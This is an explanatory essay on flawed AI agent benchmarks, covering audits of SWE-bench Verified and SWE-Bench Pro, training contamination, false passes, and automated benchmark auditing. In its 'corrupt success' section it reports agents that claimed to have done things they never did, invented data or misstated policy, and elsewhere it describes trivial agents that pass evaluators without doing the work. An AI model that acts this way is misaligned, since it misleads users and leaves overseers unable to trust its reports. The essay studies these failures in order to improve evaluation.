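The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that give a value's expected type. For `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show something like "a : String". An agent could fix this by editing the existing drawing code or by adding a helper function under any name. The developer who fixed it added a helper called `get_annotation`, and the test file starts by importing a function of that name. If the function doesn't exist, Python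 stops with an import error before running any test in the file, so the attempt fails even if its diagrams are correct.

In sympy-18199 the tests are too wide. SymPy is a Python library for algebra, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue reports that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. In the user's example, a is 17², n is 5 and p is 17, so 0⁵ and 17² both leave a remainder of 0.

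Adding the missing zero would take only a few lines of code. But the original pull request fixed three issues at once, and its changes included support for non-prime values of p. The instruction describes only the missing zero, while the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

Both tasks are underdetermined, and an automated audit by Wang and colleagues also flagged them. Naming the function in the instruction could fix the pylint task, as could a test that checks the diagram instead. Fixing the SymPy task means either adding the two missing issues to the instruction or deleting their tests.

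The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI selected because o3 had trouble with them. The 82 defective tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If the engineers were right about those 82, then 16.4% is a minimum, because they didn't review the other 362 tasks. If 5% of those were defective too, the total would be 100 tasks, or 20%. Even the minimum is well above the 5–10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

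Defects on this scale were easy to miss while models were weak. GPT-4o failed 334 of the 500 tasks in 2024, so the 82 defective tasks could account for at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 96 tasks, and the 82 could account for most of them.

### When a model remembers the fix

If the 82 defective tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could score above about 84% on SWE-bench Verified. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% in June 2026. If the model ran the full benchmark, it failed about 22 tasks and must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 defective ones.

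A likely reason is that models had seen the tasks in training. The issues and fixes behind SWE-bench are public, and AI companies train models on public code. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' performance on tasks from before and after the start of that year. Most models did about equally well on both, but none solved even 5% of the tasks, so any effect would have been small. OpenAI warned in 2024 that large models had probably seen the tasks.

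The evidence was much stronger by 2026, when GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the instruction. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1, and guessed that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

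The model could have learned this without seeing the benchmark, because the parameter is in Django's public release notes. Knowing a library's release notes is normally useful, but the code in this task predates that release, so the notes supplied a name that nobody could have worked out from the issue.

OpenAI also tested whether models could reproduce the fixes from memory. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the gold patch, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns. A model judge then checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for another task from a fragment of its description. All three had clearly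 seen some of the tasks, but the test doesn't show how much this exposure raised their scores.

Remembering the fix distorts scores more on defective tasks than on sound ones. It helps on a sound task, but a good programmer can solve that task without having seen it. On a task like pylint-4551, remembering the fix may be the only dependable way to pass. Suppose 418 tasks are sound and 82 require an unstated name. Agent A solves 85% of the sound tasks and none of the others, for a score of 71%. Agent B solves 80% of the sound tasks and passes 40 of the others by remembering the names, so it scores 75% and ranks above A despite being worse at programming.

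Memorization can also hide defects from auditors. If o3 passed a defective task every time because it had memorized the fix, the engineers did not review that task. This is another reason to treat 16% as a minimum.

However, models pass some defective tasks without relying on memory. OpenAI concedes that some models might think of adding a function called `get_annotation`, since that is a natural name for a function that reads annotations. Claude Mythos 5's roughly 60 passes could be a mix of recall and good guesses, and the engineers may have judged some of the tasks too harshly.

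### A replacement with more human work

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) describes 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. The gold patches average 107 lines of code across four files, compared with 33 lines across fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench. To make it less likely that models had trained on the tasks, the team bought private code from startups and otherwise chose projects whose licences discourage companies from training on them.

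They also tried to prevent failures like the one in pylint-4551. Human experts rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on the gold patch and the tests. If the tests expected particular class or function names, the instruction gave them. The team ran every test three times to remove unreliable ones, and people removed tests that were too broad or irrelevant. The best model at the time, GPT-5, scored 23.3% on the public tasks.

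*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reported an audit in which Claude analysed 100 randomly chosen tasks. The requirements lists often went well beyond what the tests checked, and many tests barely checked the requested feature.

In one task, a test's expected answer is wrong. The task comes from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, and involves an operator that should return "true" when a value is not in a list. Flipt's developers had mistakenly made it behave like the opposite operator, and the benchmark stored the tests from before they corrected it. One test checks whether 3 is absent from the list [5, 3.14159, 4] and expects "false". An agent that follows the requirements fails, while the gold patch passes because it contains the same mistake. This label error remained even though people wrote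 the requirements and checked the tests.

### OpenAI's second audit

OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the results to 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of those 286 tasks followed.

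In one review, AI agents inspected each project's code, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. Access to the code helped them distinguish real gaps in the instructions from those an agent could fill by looking at how the project usually does things. After several passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. In total, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged broken.

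In the other review, five engineers examined each task, forming their own view from the instruction, the tests and the gold patch before looking at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. Since both reviews covered the same 286 tasks, at least 163 must have been judged broken by both (200 + 249 − 286). "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, so the 37 tasks they didn't count as broken were probably still doubtful.

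Most of the defects were of four types:

- **Overly strict tests** require details of the implementation that the instruction doesn't give.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

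OpenAI now uses "underspecified prompts" for what it called "wide tests" in February. Both terms refer to the same mismatch between the instruction and the tests, but the new one places the fault in the instruction instead of the tests.

The engineers' choice of defect type overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. This measures agreement on the type of defect, not on whether a task was broken, and it probably makes the agents look slightly better than they were, because the engineers often gave a task several labels, which makes an overlap more likely. The two groups differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers labeled the main defect in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in only 4.1%.

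OpenAI estimated from the two counts that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it retracted its earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI attributes much of the problem to the issues and pull requests from which the tasks were built. These are part of a long exchange between people who can ask one another questions, so they don't always form a self-contained task.

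OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, since its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, behind Claude Mythos 5 at 80.3%. But outsiders had reached similar conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong post audited the whole set and considered 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

In May 2026, Datacurve checked individual test verdicts from its own benchmark, DeepSWE, and a competitor, SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random from each, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a model judge whether each attempt solved the problem. Based on those judgments, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE.

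Datacurve's 24% estimate comes from a comparison between its own benchmark and a rival's, and the judge can be wrong. The sample was only 30 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 8 points if a defect affects every attempt at a task alike. The rate also can't hold for every model. If tests rejected 24% of correct work, even a perfect agent would score only 76%, which is less than Claude Mythos 5 scored. Either the 30 tasks had unusually strict tests, or the strongest models are better at producing the details that the tests require.

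### What 80.3% means if 30% of the tasks are broken

Claude Mythos 5's score of 80.3% on the public tasks means it passed 587 of 731. The agent-assisted count is 200 broken tasks, which leaves 531 sound ones. Even if the model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 587 − 531 = 56 broken ones, which contribute 7.7 percentage points to its score. The engineers' count leaves only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 passes, or 14.4 points, come from broken tasks.

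Those minimums assume a perfect record on the sound tasks. With a 90% pass rate there, the numbers are much larger:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Broken tasks passed, if the model passes all sound tasks | 56 (28%) | 105 (42%) |
| Broken tasks passed, if the model passes 90% of sound tasks | 109 (55%) | 153 (62%) |

So agents can pass some broken tasks. Low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass, but they don't explain all of these passes. They were the main defect in about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. Even if the model passed all of those and every sound task, it must also have passed at least 26 or 36 tasks, depending on the count, that had a different main defect, usually one that makes correct solutions fail. It may have inferred what the tests checked for from the surrounding code, or seen the fix in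 training. In February OpenAI found signs that models had been exposed to SWE-Bench Pro too, though these were rarer and weaker than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch.

The score is consistent with a pass rate on the sound tasks of anywhere from 73% to 100%. The model passed 387 of the 531 sound tasks if it passed all 200 broken ones, and all 531 if it passed only 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, the range is 70% to 100%.

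Anyone with the stored verdicts and a list of the broken tasks could recalculate the score without those tasks. OpenAI released all its reviewers' annotations in 2024, but Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that it published no labels for individual tasks after either of the 2026 audits. As a result, outsiders can't check OpenAI's judgments, and Scale AI can't use them to repair the benchmark.

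Scale AI doesn't seem to have replied to the audit publicly. It had already removed some faulty tests on 9 February, including some that worked only in 2025, according to the repository notes for Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. In October 2026, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* web page didn't mention the audit. Its text still gave the top models' scores as around 23%, although the leaderboard below listed the first entry at 61.5%. The closest thing to a reply is SWE-Bench Pro V2, the revision by Dan and colleagues.

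## When do benchmarks pass work that is wrong?

Many audits of agent benchmarks examine only failures. OpenAI's engineers, for example, reviewed the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 kept failing. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) rechecked 150 attempts marked as failures, made by agents that operate websites and desktop software. They point out that a sample of only failures can't show how many passes are wrong.

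False passes are harder to spot than false failures. A false failure usually leaves evidence, such as a requested refund that is in the database despite a "fail" verdict. To spot a false pass, a reviewer has to notice something missing, such as a case that the tests never tried. A task that every agent wrongly passes also attracts less attention than one that every agent fails, because it looks easy.

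Even people who check successes miss some of the wrong ones. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 apparent successes from *AgentRewardBench*, a collection of web-agent attempts with human labels, and rejected eight. In one rejected attempt, the agent had to find the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one pictured with a phone screenshot.

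Auditing only failures also biases the corrected score upward, because the audit can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 attempts, nine of those passes are false, and six of its 40 failures are false. Auditing only the failures raises the score to 66, but the true score is 60 − 9 + 6 = 57.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 widely used benchmarks and the problems that others had reported in them. It rests on two conditions:

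- **Task validity:** an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** the evaluator gives a pass if and only if the agent succeeded at the task.

A pass is good evidence of ability only if both task validity and outcome validity hold. In the kettle task, a customer message that reveals the $46.00 breaks task validity, and a text search that finds "46.00" inside "$146.00" breaks outcome validity.

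The checklist has ten checks for task validity. Three concern tools. The benchmark should state their versions, make sure outside services are available, and stop the run if one goes down. Three concern the environment, which should contain nothing left over from earlier attempts, keep the ground truth out of the agent's reach, and stay the same after release. The other four are to verify the ground truth, confirm that each task is solvable, supply a program that solves it, and investigate odd results in trial runs.

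The 20 checks for outcome validity depend on what the evaluator looks at:

| What the evaluator marks | What the checklist asks for |
|---|---|
| Text, by comparison with a stored answer | Accept equivalent wording and extra words, notice negation, and don't reward guesses or indiscriminate answers |
| Text, by a model judge | Evidence that the judge is accurate, consistent and hard to manipulate |
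| Code | Verified tests with measured coverage, inputs that include edge cases and affect the output, and results that don't vary from run to run |
| A changed database, file or website | Accept every state that a success can produce, check for unwanted changes elsewhere, and require a state that trivial changes won't reach |
| The final answer to a reasoning problem | State the required format and make lucky guesses unlikely |
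| A quality score | Use a measure that an agent can't raise without doing the work |

Another 13 checks cover reporting. They include publishing the data and code, estimating the effect of known flaws, giving statistical uncertainty, and comparing agents with people and with trivial programs.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven failed at least one check for task validity, seven failed at least one for outcome validity, and none met all the reporting criteria. Only GAIA, a test of general assistants, reported a score for something like a trivial agent, in this case a search engine.

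A benchmark can meet a check for task validity and still contain unsound tasks. SWE-bench Verified got full marks for task validity in the assessment, partly because each task came with a developer's working fix, but OpenAI's engineers later judged 82 of its 500 tasks defective.

The assessment also covers only benchmarks that leading AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025, and some have changed since. Newer benchmark papers include self-assessments based on the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, goes through the checklist's three parts and identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the benchmark's main gap.

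### The agent that does nothing

In some τ-bench tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, see that the policy rules out the change, and refuse. The correct final database is therefore the same as the initial one.

Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that ends the conversation immediately. It leaves the database unchanged, as these tasks require, so r_action = 1. The tasks require no specific text in the agent's messages, so r_output = 1 too. The product is 1, so the attempt passes even though the agent never looked up the ticket or answered the customer.

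This agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, it beat the GPT-4o agent, which passed about 35%. Because it is perfectly consistent, its pass^5 on those tasks is also 38%, while a real agent's pass^5 is normally lower than its success rate.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%, but a real agent's score is not necessarily 38 points too high. A competent agent also leaves the database unchanged on these tasks, and it deserves to pass if it checked the policy and explained the refusal. However, the evaluator can't distinguish this agent from one that crashed.

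The do-nothing score still helps in interpreting other scores. If an agent passes 30 of the 50 airline tasks, including all 19 that the do-nothing agent passes, its overall score is 60%. But it has passed only 11 of the 31 tasks where doing nothing fails, or 35%. An evaluator could also require the agent to tell the customer that the change isn't allowed, so that an agent that says nothing would fail.

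This example could reasonably fall under either of the checklist's two conditions. Zhu and colleagues introduce it as a failure of task validity, since an agent can pass without understanding ticket rules, but their detailed assessment records it under outcome validity and gives τ-bench full marks for task validity. Their count of seven benchmarks with task-validity problems depends on which classification is used.

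### Errors of up to 100%

Zhu and colleagues report that these flaws can distort performance estimates by up to 100% in relative terms. An agent can pass some evaluators without doing the task, and on the coding benchmark SWE-Lancer it could score 100% that way. That entire score is error, so the relative error is 100%. The same is true of the do-nothing agent's 38%. These are worst cases for agents that do no work, so they don't show that published scores are typically off by that much.

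The other measured errors are smaller and have more ordinary causes. KernelBench tasks require fast programs for graphics chips, which are tested on random numbers. The tests vary the numbers but not the size of the input or its layout in memory, so a program that breaks on other layouts can pass. In a few tasks, the correct output is the same whatever the numbers are. For example, one function takes the mean of a softmax, which turns n numbers into n shares that add up to 1, so the mean is always 1/n.

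To measure the effect, the team had OpenAI's o3-mini write extra tests, checked them by hand, and ran them on existing generated programs. The share of programs originally counted as correct was 31 percentage points too high.

Thin tests are also a problem in SWE-bench, as they are in SWE-Bench Pro. Zhu and colleagues take an example from UTBoost. The task was to make a curve-fitting function in the Python library seaborn cope with missing data. The test removed x and y from the same rows. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from x and y separately, and it passed. Suppose instead that x is missing from the second row and y from the third:

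| Row | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | missing | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | missing |

Dropping the missing values from each list separately leaves x = 1, 3 and y = 10, 20. The lists are the same length, so the patch would raise no error, but it would pair 3 with 20, which come from different rows.

Model judges can also be too lenient. One task in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, and the judge accepted the answer even though the total is 53. This and other marking problems inflated WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

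OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, had the opposite problem of failing correct work. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score by 28 points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the estimate implies that the agent would otherwise have passed every broken task.

The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. One of the benchmark's checks treated signs of an attempted attack as proof that the attack worked, which inflated performance by 32.5 points.

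### Corrupt success

Besides passing work that is missing or wrong, a benchmark can pass an agent that reaches the right end state but breaks the rules on the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this "corrupt success" and measures how often it happens on τ-bench.

They give each attempt a 0 or 1 on six questions:

- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Were its statements about the policy true?
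- Did it do what it claimed to have done?
- Did it report data as the tools had returned it?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's direct questions, or explain why not?

A 0 on any question counts as a violation. The stricter verdict is the benchmark's own verdict multiplied by all six answers, so it is 1 only if the attempt passed the benchmark and had no violations. An agent that refunds the right $46 for the kettle but tells the customer that the shop refunds delivery on every return would pass the database check and fail the second question.

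Three models attempted each task four times, and GPT-5 judged the transcripts:

| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: recorded success rate | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail: success without a violation | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Retail: share of successes with a violation | 27% | 56% | 76% |
| Airline: recorded success rate | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline: success without a violation | 44% | 30% | 9% |
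| Airline: share of successes with a violation | 27% | 38% | 78% |

Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes therefore included a violation. In retail, Mistral falls from second place to third, behind Kimi, while the airline ranking stays the same. Consistency drops even more, and no model completed more than 24% of the tasks in either domain without a violation in all four attempts.

The models broke different rules. Kimi mostly misstated the policy. Mistral often got refund sums wrong or invented flight details. GPT-5 took actions the policy forbids, and sometimes, after the customer had confirmed an action, it promised to carry it out but never called the tool.

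GPT-5 judged its own attempts as well as the other models', so its verdicts need checking. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge flagged and confirmed 94–95% for each model. The judge's mistakes included treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims. They also confirmed 89% of a separate sample of 150 of the judge's findings. The retail reversal would remain even with errors at that rate. If 11% of Mistral's flags were wrong and all of Kimi's were right, Mistral would rise to about 22%, still below Kimi's 27%. But these checks cover only the violations that the judge reported. If it missed more of GPT-5's violations than of the other models', GPT-5's lead is too large.

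Errors in the benchmark may also explain some of the corrupt successes. In airline task 44, for example, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy. Cao and colleagues also found accidental passes. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry it out.

### Should breaking the rules count as failing?

The best argument for failing an agent that breaks a rule harmlessly is that the rules protect people who don't appear in the test. Suppose an agent issues the kettle refund without asking for the confirmation that the policy requires. The simulated customer wanted a refund, so no harm is done. But the rule is meant to protect customers who would rather have a replacement, and the same agent would refund them too.

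A check of the final state can also miss a harmful action that the agent later reverses. *NFTBench* (2026) tests agents on digital tokens whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain. An agent may give another account permission to move a token and later withdraw that permission. The final state then shows no problem, but the other account could have taken the token in the meantime. Checking only the final state missed 63 failures that checking the full trajectory caught. This raised scores by up to 3.1 points and reversed the order of two pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking, a much smaller effect than Cao and colleagues found.

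Benchmarks that check only the agent's final reply can also pass wrong work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which covers business software, reports 650 runs across 16 systems in which the reply passed but the run failed the full check.

However, end states are much easier to judge than the routes agents take to reach them. Yao and colleagues chose to compare databases because agents can take many routes through the same task, and judging those routes usually takes people, whose judgments are subjective and noisy. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* supports this view, since its automatic verifiers agreed with human labels more often about the outcome than about the process.

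The rate of violations also depends heavily on which rules count. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores on τ²-bench, and found a procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). One common violation was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same step. The instructions forbid this, but it need not affect the result, and few shops would consider a refund a failure because of it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every violation as equally serious, and suggest weighting them by risk.

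In τ-bench, the policy is part of the instruction, so an agent that breaks it hasn't done everything it was asked to do. That is a good reason to call a pass false when the agent takes a forbidden action or misinforms the customer, but a weaker one when the rule concerns message format. Publishing the rate of correct end states alongside the rate of correct end states without a serious violation would show readers how many passes involve such a violation. The benchmark's author should decide which violations are serious before seeing any results, since the choice can change the ranking.

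### Tools that report work they didn't do

Checks on end states and checks on procedures both assume that the benchmark's tools work. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, tested that assumption by treating each tool's description as a contract. If the description says the tool makes a change, that change should appear in the data, and if it states a condition, the tool should reject any call that doesn't meet it. Where they could run the tools, they used a program to record the data before and after each call and compare the difference with the contract.

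They audited 34 tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects:

| Benchmark | Tools audited | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench (patient records) | 3 | Reports that it has updated a record, but changes nothing |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 19 | Adds mobile data to suspended lines; doesn't free the seats on a cancelled booking |
| AgentDojo (tool use under attack) | 7 | Can't switch off a recurring payment; loses the end time of a car rental; ignores the email address for an invitation |
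| MM-ToolSandbox (tasks with images) | 5 | Ignores the requested sort order |

The MedAgentBench defect matters most because it affects the grade. When an agent submits a change to a patient's record, the tool reports that the request was "executed successfully", but the benchmark's code never makes the change. The evaluator then treats the success message as evidence of the change and never checks the record.

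The MedAgentBench paper documents this simplification, but the agent's instructions don't mention it. Bellibatlu and colleagues consider a simplification harmless only if the agent can see it. An agent that did everything right and then checked its work would find no new record. The scores for these tasks, which range from 0% to 71% across twelve models, can still show which models write correct requests, but not that any model updated a record.

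The mobile-data defect shows how an evaluator can depend on a faulty tool. The tool's description requires an active line, but the check was disabled in the code. In one test, the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and billed the customer $80. The team then changed the 1,120 telecom reference solutions that use this tool so that the line was suspended during the top-up and restored afterwards. The evaluator passed all 1,120 modified solutions. After the team repaired the tool, it refused the top-up, and the evaluator failed all of them.

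However, those paths were artificial. None of τ²-bench's own reference solutions triggers either of its two defects. The team doesn't know how often agents trigger them and doesn't correct any published score.

They also warn against treating seven out of 34 as a defect rate. They included two of the benchmarks in the audit because they already knew of defects in them, and they picked the tools by hand in the other two. They give a rate only for AgentDojo, where they later checked all 25 tools that change data and found that at least five did not match their descriptions.

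A clean result from the checking program is also weak evidence that a tool has no defects. The program caught 11 of the 51 defects that the team planted in real tools. It missed most of the others because its test calls never triggered them, although the contract usually covered them. Reading the code by hand turned up six of the seven confirmed defects, and an automatic scan turned up the other.

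## How common are wrong verdicts across agent benchmarks?

Most of the error rates so far describe a single benchmark, often one chosen because people already suspected a problem. Three audits from 2026 are broader, though their headline error rates measure different things. One used an AI agent to inspect tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a rate of 25.7%. Another rechecked failed attempts by agents that operate websites and desktop software, and reported 15.3%. The third compared benchmark verdicts with expert verdicts on tool-calling tasks and reported 18.5%.

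### An AI agent that reads the tasks

Reading tens of thousands of tasks by hand would cost too much, so Wang and colleagues built Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), which uses two AI agents. The first downloads a benchmark's code and data, then writes and runs a script that creates a record for each task. Each record contains the instruction, the reference answer, the location of the tests and a description of how scoring works. The second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, takes each task in a fresh session, opens the files and looks for mismatches between the instruction and what the evaluator requires. It must cite a file as evidence for every problem it reports.

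The auditor rates each problem by judging whether most of five hypothetical developers, all experienced in the field, would produce work that the tests accept if they were given the instruction without the tests. If so, the task is clean. A *minor* defect is a gap that a competent developer could bridge with deliberate work, such as reading reference documents, though some would choose another reasonable interpretation and fail. A *major* defect is one that no amount of expertise could overcome. A hard task with a clear instruction counts as clean, because the scale measures only whether people can tell what the task requires.

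One major defect is in a Terminal-Bench 2 task that requires the agent to run Windows 3.11 in an emulator and let outside programs send key presses to Windows. The emulator offers several ways to do this, but the test tries only a connection at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, a path the instruction doesn't mention.

In static mode, ABA's auditor reads only the task's files; in trajectory mode, it also reads recorded attempts and test results. The 25.7% comes from static mode, which costs about $0.60 per task.

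The team took benchmarks that appeared in at least two of five recent model announcements, and added benchmarks from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They left out fields such as audio, as well as benchmarks with subjective grading. For large benchmarks they audited only some of the tasks, often 200 or 500. Of the 34,285 tasks audited, 8,819 had a major defect:

| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | With a major defect | With only minor defects |
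|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medical | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
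| All | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

The overall rate is a poor guide to agent benchmarks. In the agent and coding groups combined, 1,399 of 8,378 tasks (16.7%) had a major defect. Defect rates vary far more between individual agent benchmarks than between groups. The auditor found major defects in 44 of 108 tasks in Toolathlon, which tests long tasks across many applications, and in 60 of 369 in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. It found none in the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench.

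### How often the auditor is right

People reviewed 56 of the major findings from static mode, fully agreeing with 73% and at least partially agreeing with 91%. (An appendix gives the sample as 54, but no whole number of findings out of 54 rounds to 73%.) Because the sample is small, the true rate of full agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 83%. Reviewers fully agreed with 63% of 30 minor findings, and with 92% of 25 major findings from trajectory mode on SWE-bench Verified.

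Some of the findings that reviewers rejected may have been right. In one Toolathlon task, the agent must give the source of each of 20 AI models, preferring official websites, then official code repositories. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the evaluator accepts only the address of a private user's copy of the code. The auditor called this a major defect, but the reviewer disagreed. Wang and colleagues don't explain why, and on the facts they give, the auditor seems to have the better case.

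A bigger weakness is that the static findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks, none of them in the safety or medical groups, which have the highest defect rates. In those groups, the auditor reported major defects in 115 of 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench and 195 of 200 in ClinBench. When the auditor flags nearly every task, it is probably repeating one judgment about the whole benchmark, and if that judgment is wrong, nearly 200 findings are wrong too. Excluding the safety and medical groups lowers the overall rate from 25.7% to 20.9%.

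The auditor also misses defects. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had separately proposed fixes for 22 tasks, from which Wang and colleagues extracted 21 issues. In trajectory mode, with the older Claude Opus 4.6, the auditor found 14 of the 21. One issue it missed was an unstated rule that a database file must stay identical byte for byte. On two scientific benchmarks whose known defects Tu and colleagues had listed, the auditor found 15 of 24 (62.5%) and 10 of 12 (83.3%).

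Another test of an AI auditor gave lower figures. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (2026) evaluated an agent running on GPT-5.4 on defects that benchmark authors had acknowledged in later updates. The agent identified 35–60% of them in SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. It got credit only for naming the right defect; counting any complaint about a defective task would have overstated its detection rate by up to 54 percentage points.

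Reading trajectories helps an audit find major defects. On eight benchmarks that ABA audited in both static and trajectory mode, the share of tasks found to have a major defect was 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode. On average, static mode gave a major rating to only 53% of the major issues that trajectory mode found, and missed or downgraded the rest. Wang and colleagues still take the overlap as a sign that static mode is robust.

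The threshold for calling a task defective matters a great deal too. Other auditors have examined three of the same coding benchmarks:

| Benchmark | ABA, major only | ABA, major or minor | Other audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 21 (4%) | 57 (11%) | OpenAI: at least 82 (16%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (731 tasks) | 85 (12%) | 227 (31%) | OpenAI: 200 to 249 (27–34%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 5 (6%) | 24 (27%) | Buchanan and colleagues: 28 (31%) |

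ABA's totals are far below the others if only major defects count. Adding minor defects brings two of the three close, although the auditors may have flagged different tasks. Other people apparently consider much of what ABA calls minor serious enough to call the task broken or repair it. The major-only rate is probably too low for these coding benchmarks.

### Scores after removing the flagged tasks

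Wang and colleagues recalculated the scores on five benchmarks that publish results for each task. When they left out the tasks with any defect found in trajectory mode, scores rose by 10.5 points on average. The largest rise was 12.8 points on DABstep, a set of data-analysis tasks. The average rise was 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.

Some agents' ranks changed a lot, and the direction could depend on the threshold. These are four of the agents on SWE-bench Verified:

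| Agent | All tasks | Without major defects | Without any defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% (1st) | 84.1% (1st) | 90.8% (1st) |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% (5th) | 81.3% (7th) | 87.5% (13th) |
| Warp | 75.6% (11th) | 79.7% (15th) | 88.3% (4th) |
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 74.8% (15th) | 80.0% (14th) | 88.0% (7th) |

Warp's agent falls four places when the filter covers only major defects and rises seven when it also covers minor ones. These shifts mostly reflect how close the agents' scores are. After the broader filter, fourth and 15th place are 0.8 points apart, which is about four tasks at most. The top three agents kept their places under both filters.

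Terminal-Bench 2 has only 89 tasks, and its ranking changed more. With the broader filter applied, the agent Droid with GPT-5.3-Codex rose from seventh to second, while ForgeCode with GPT-5.4 fell from third to seventh.

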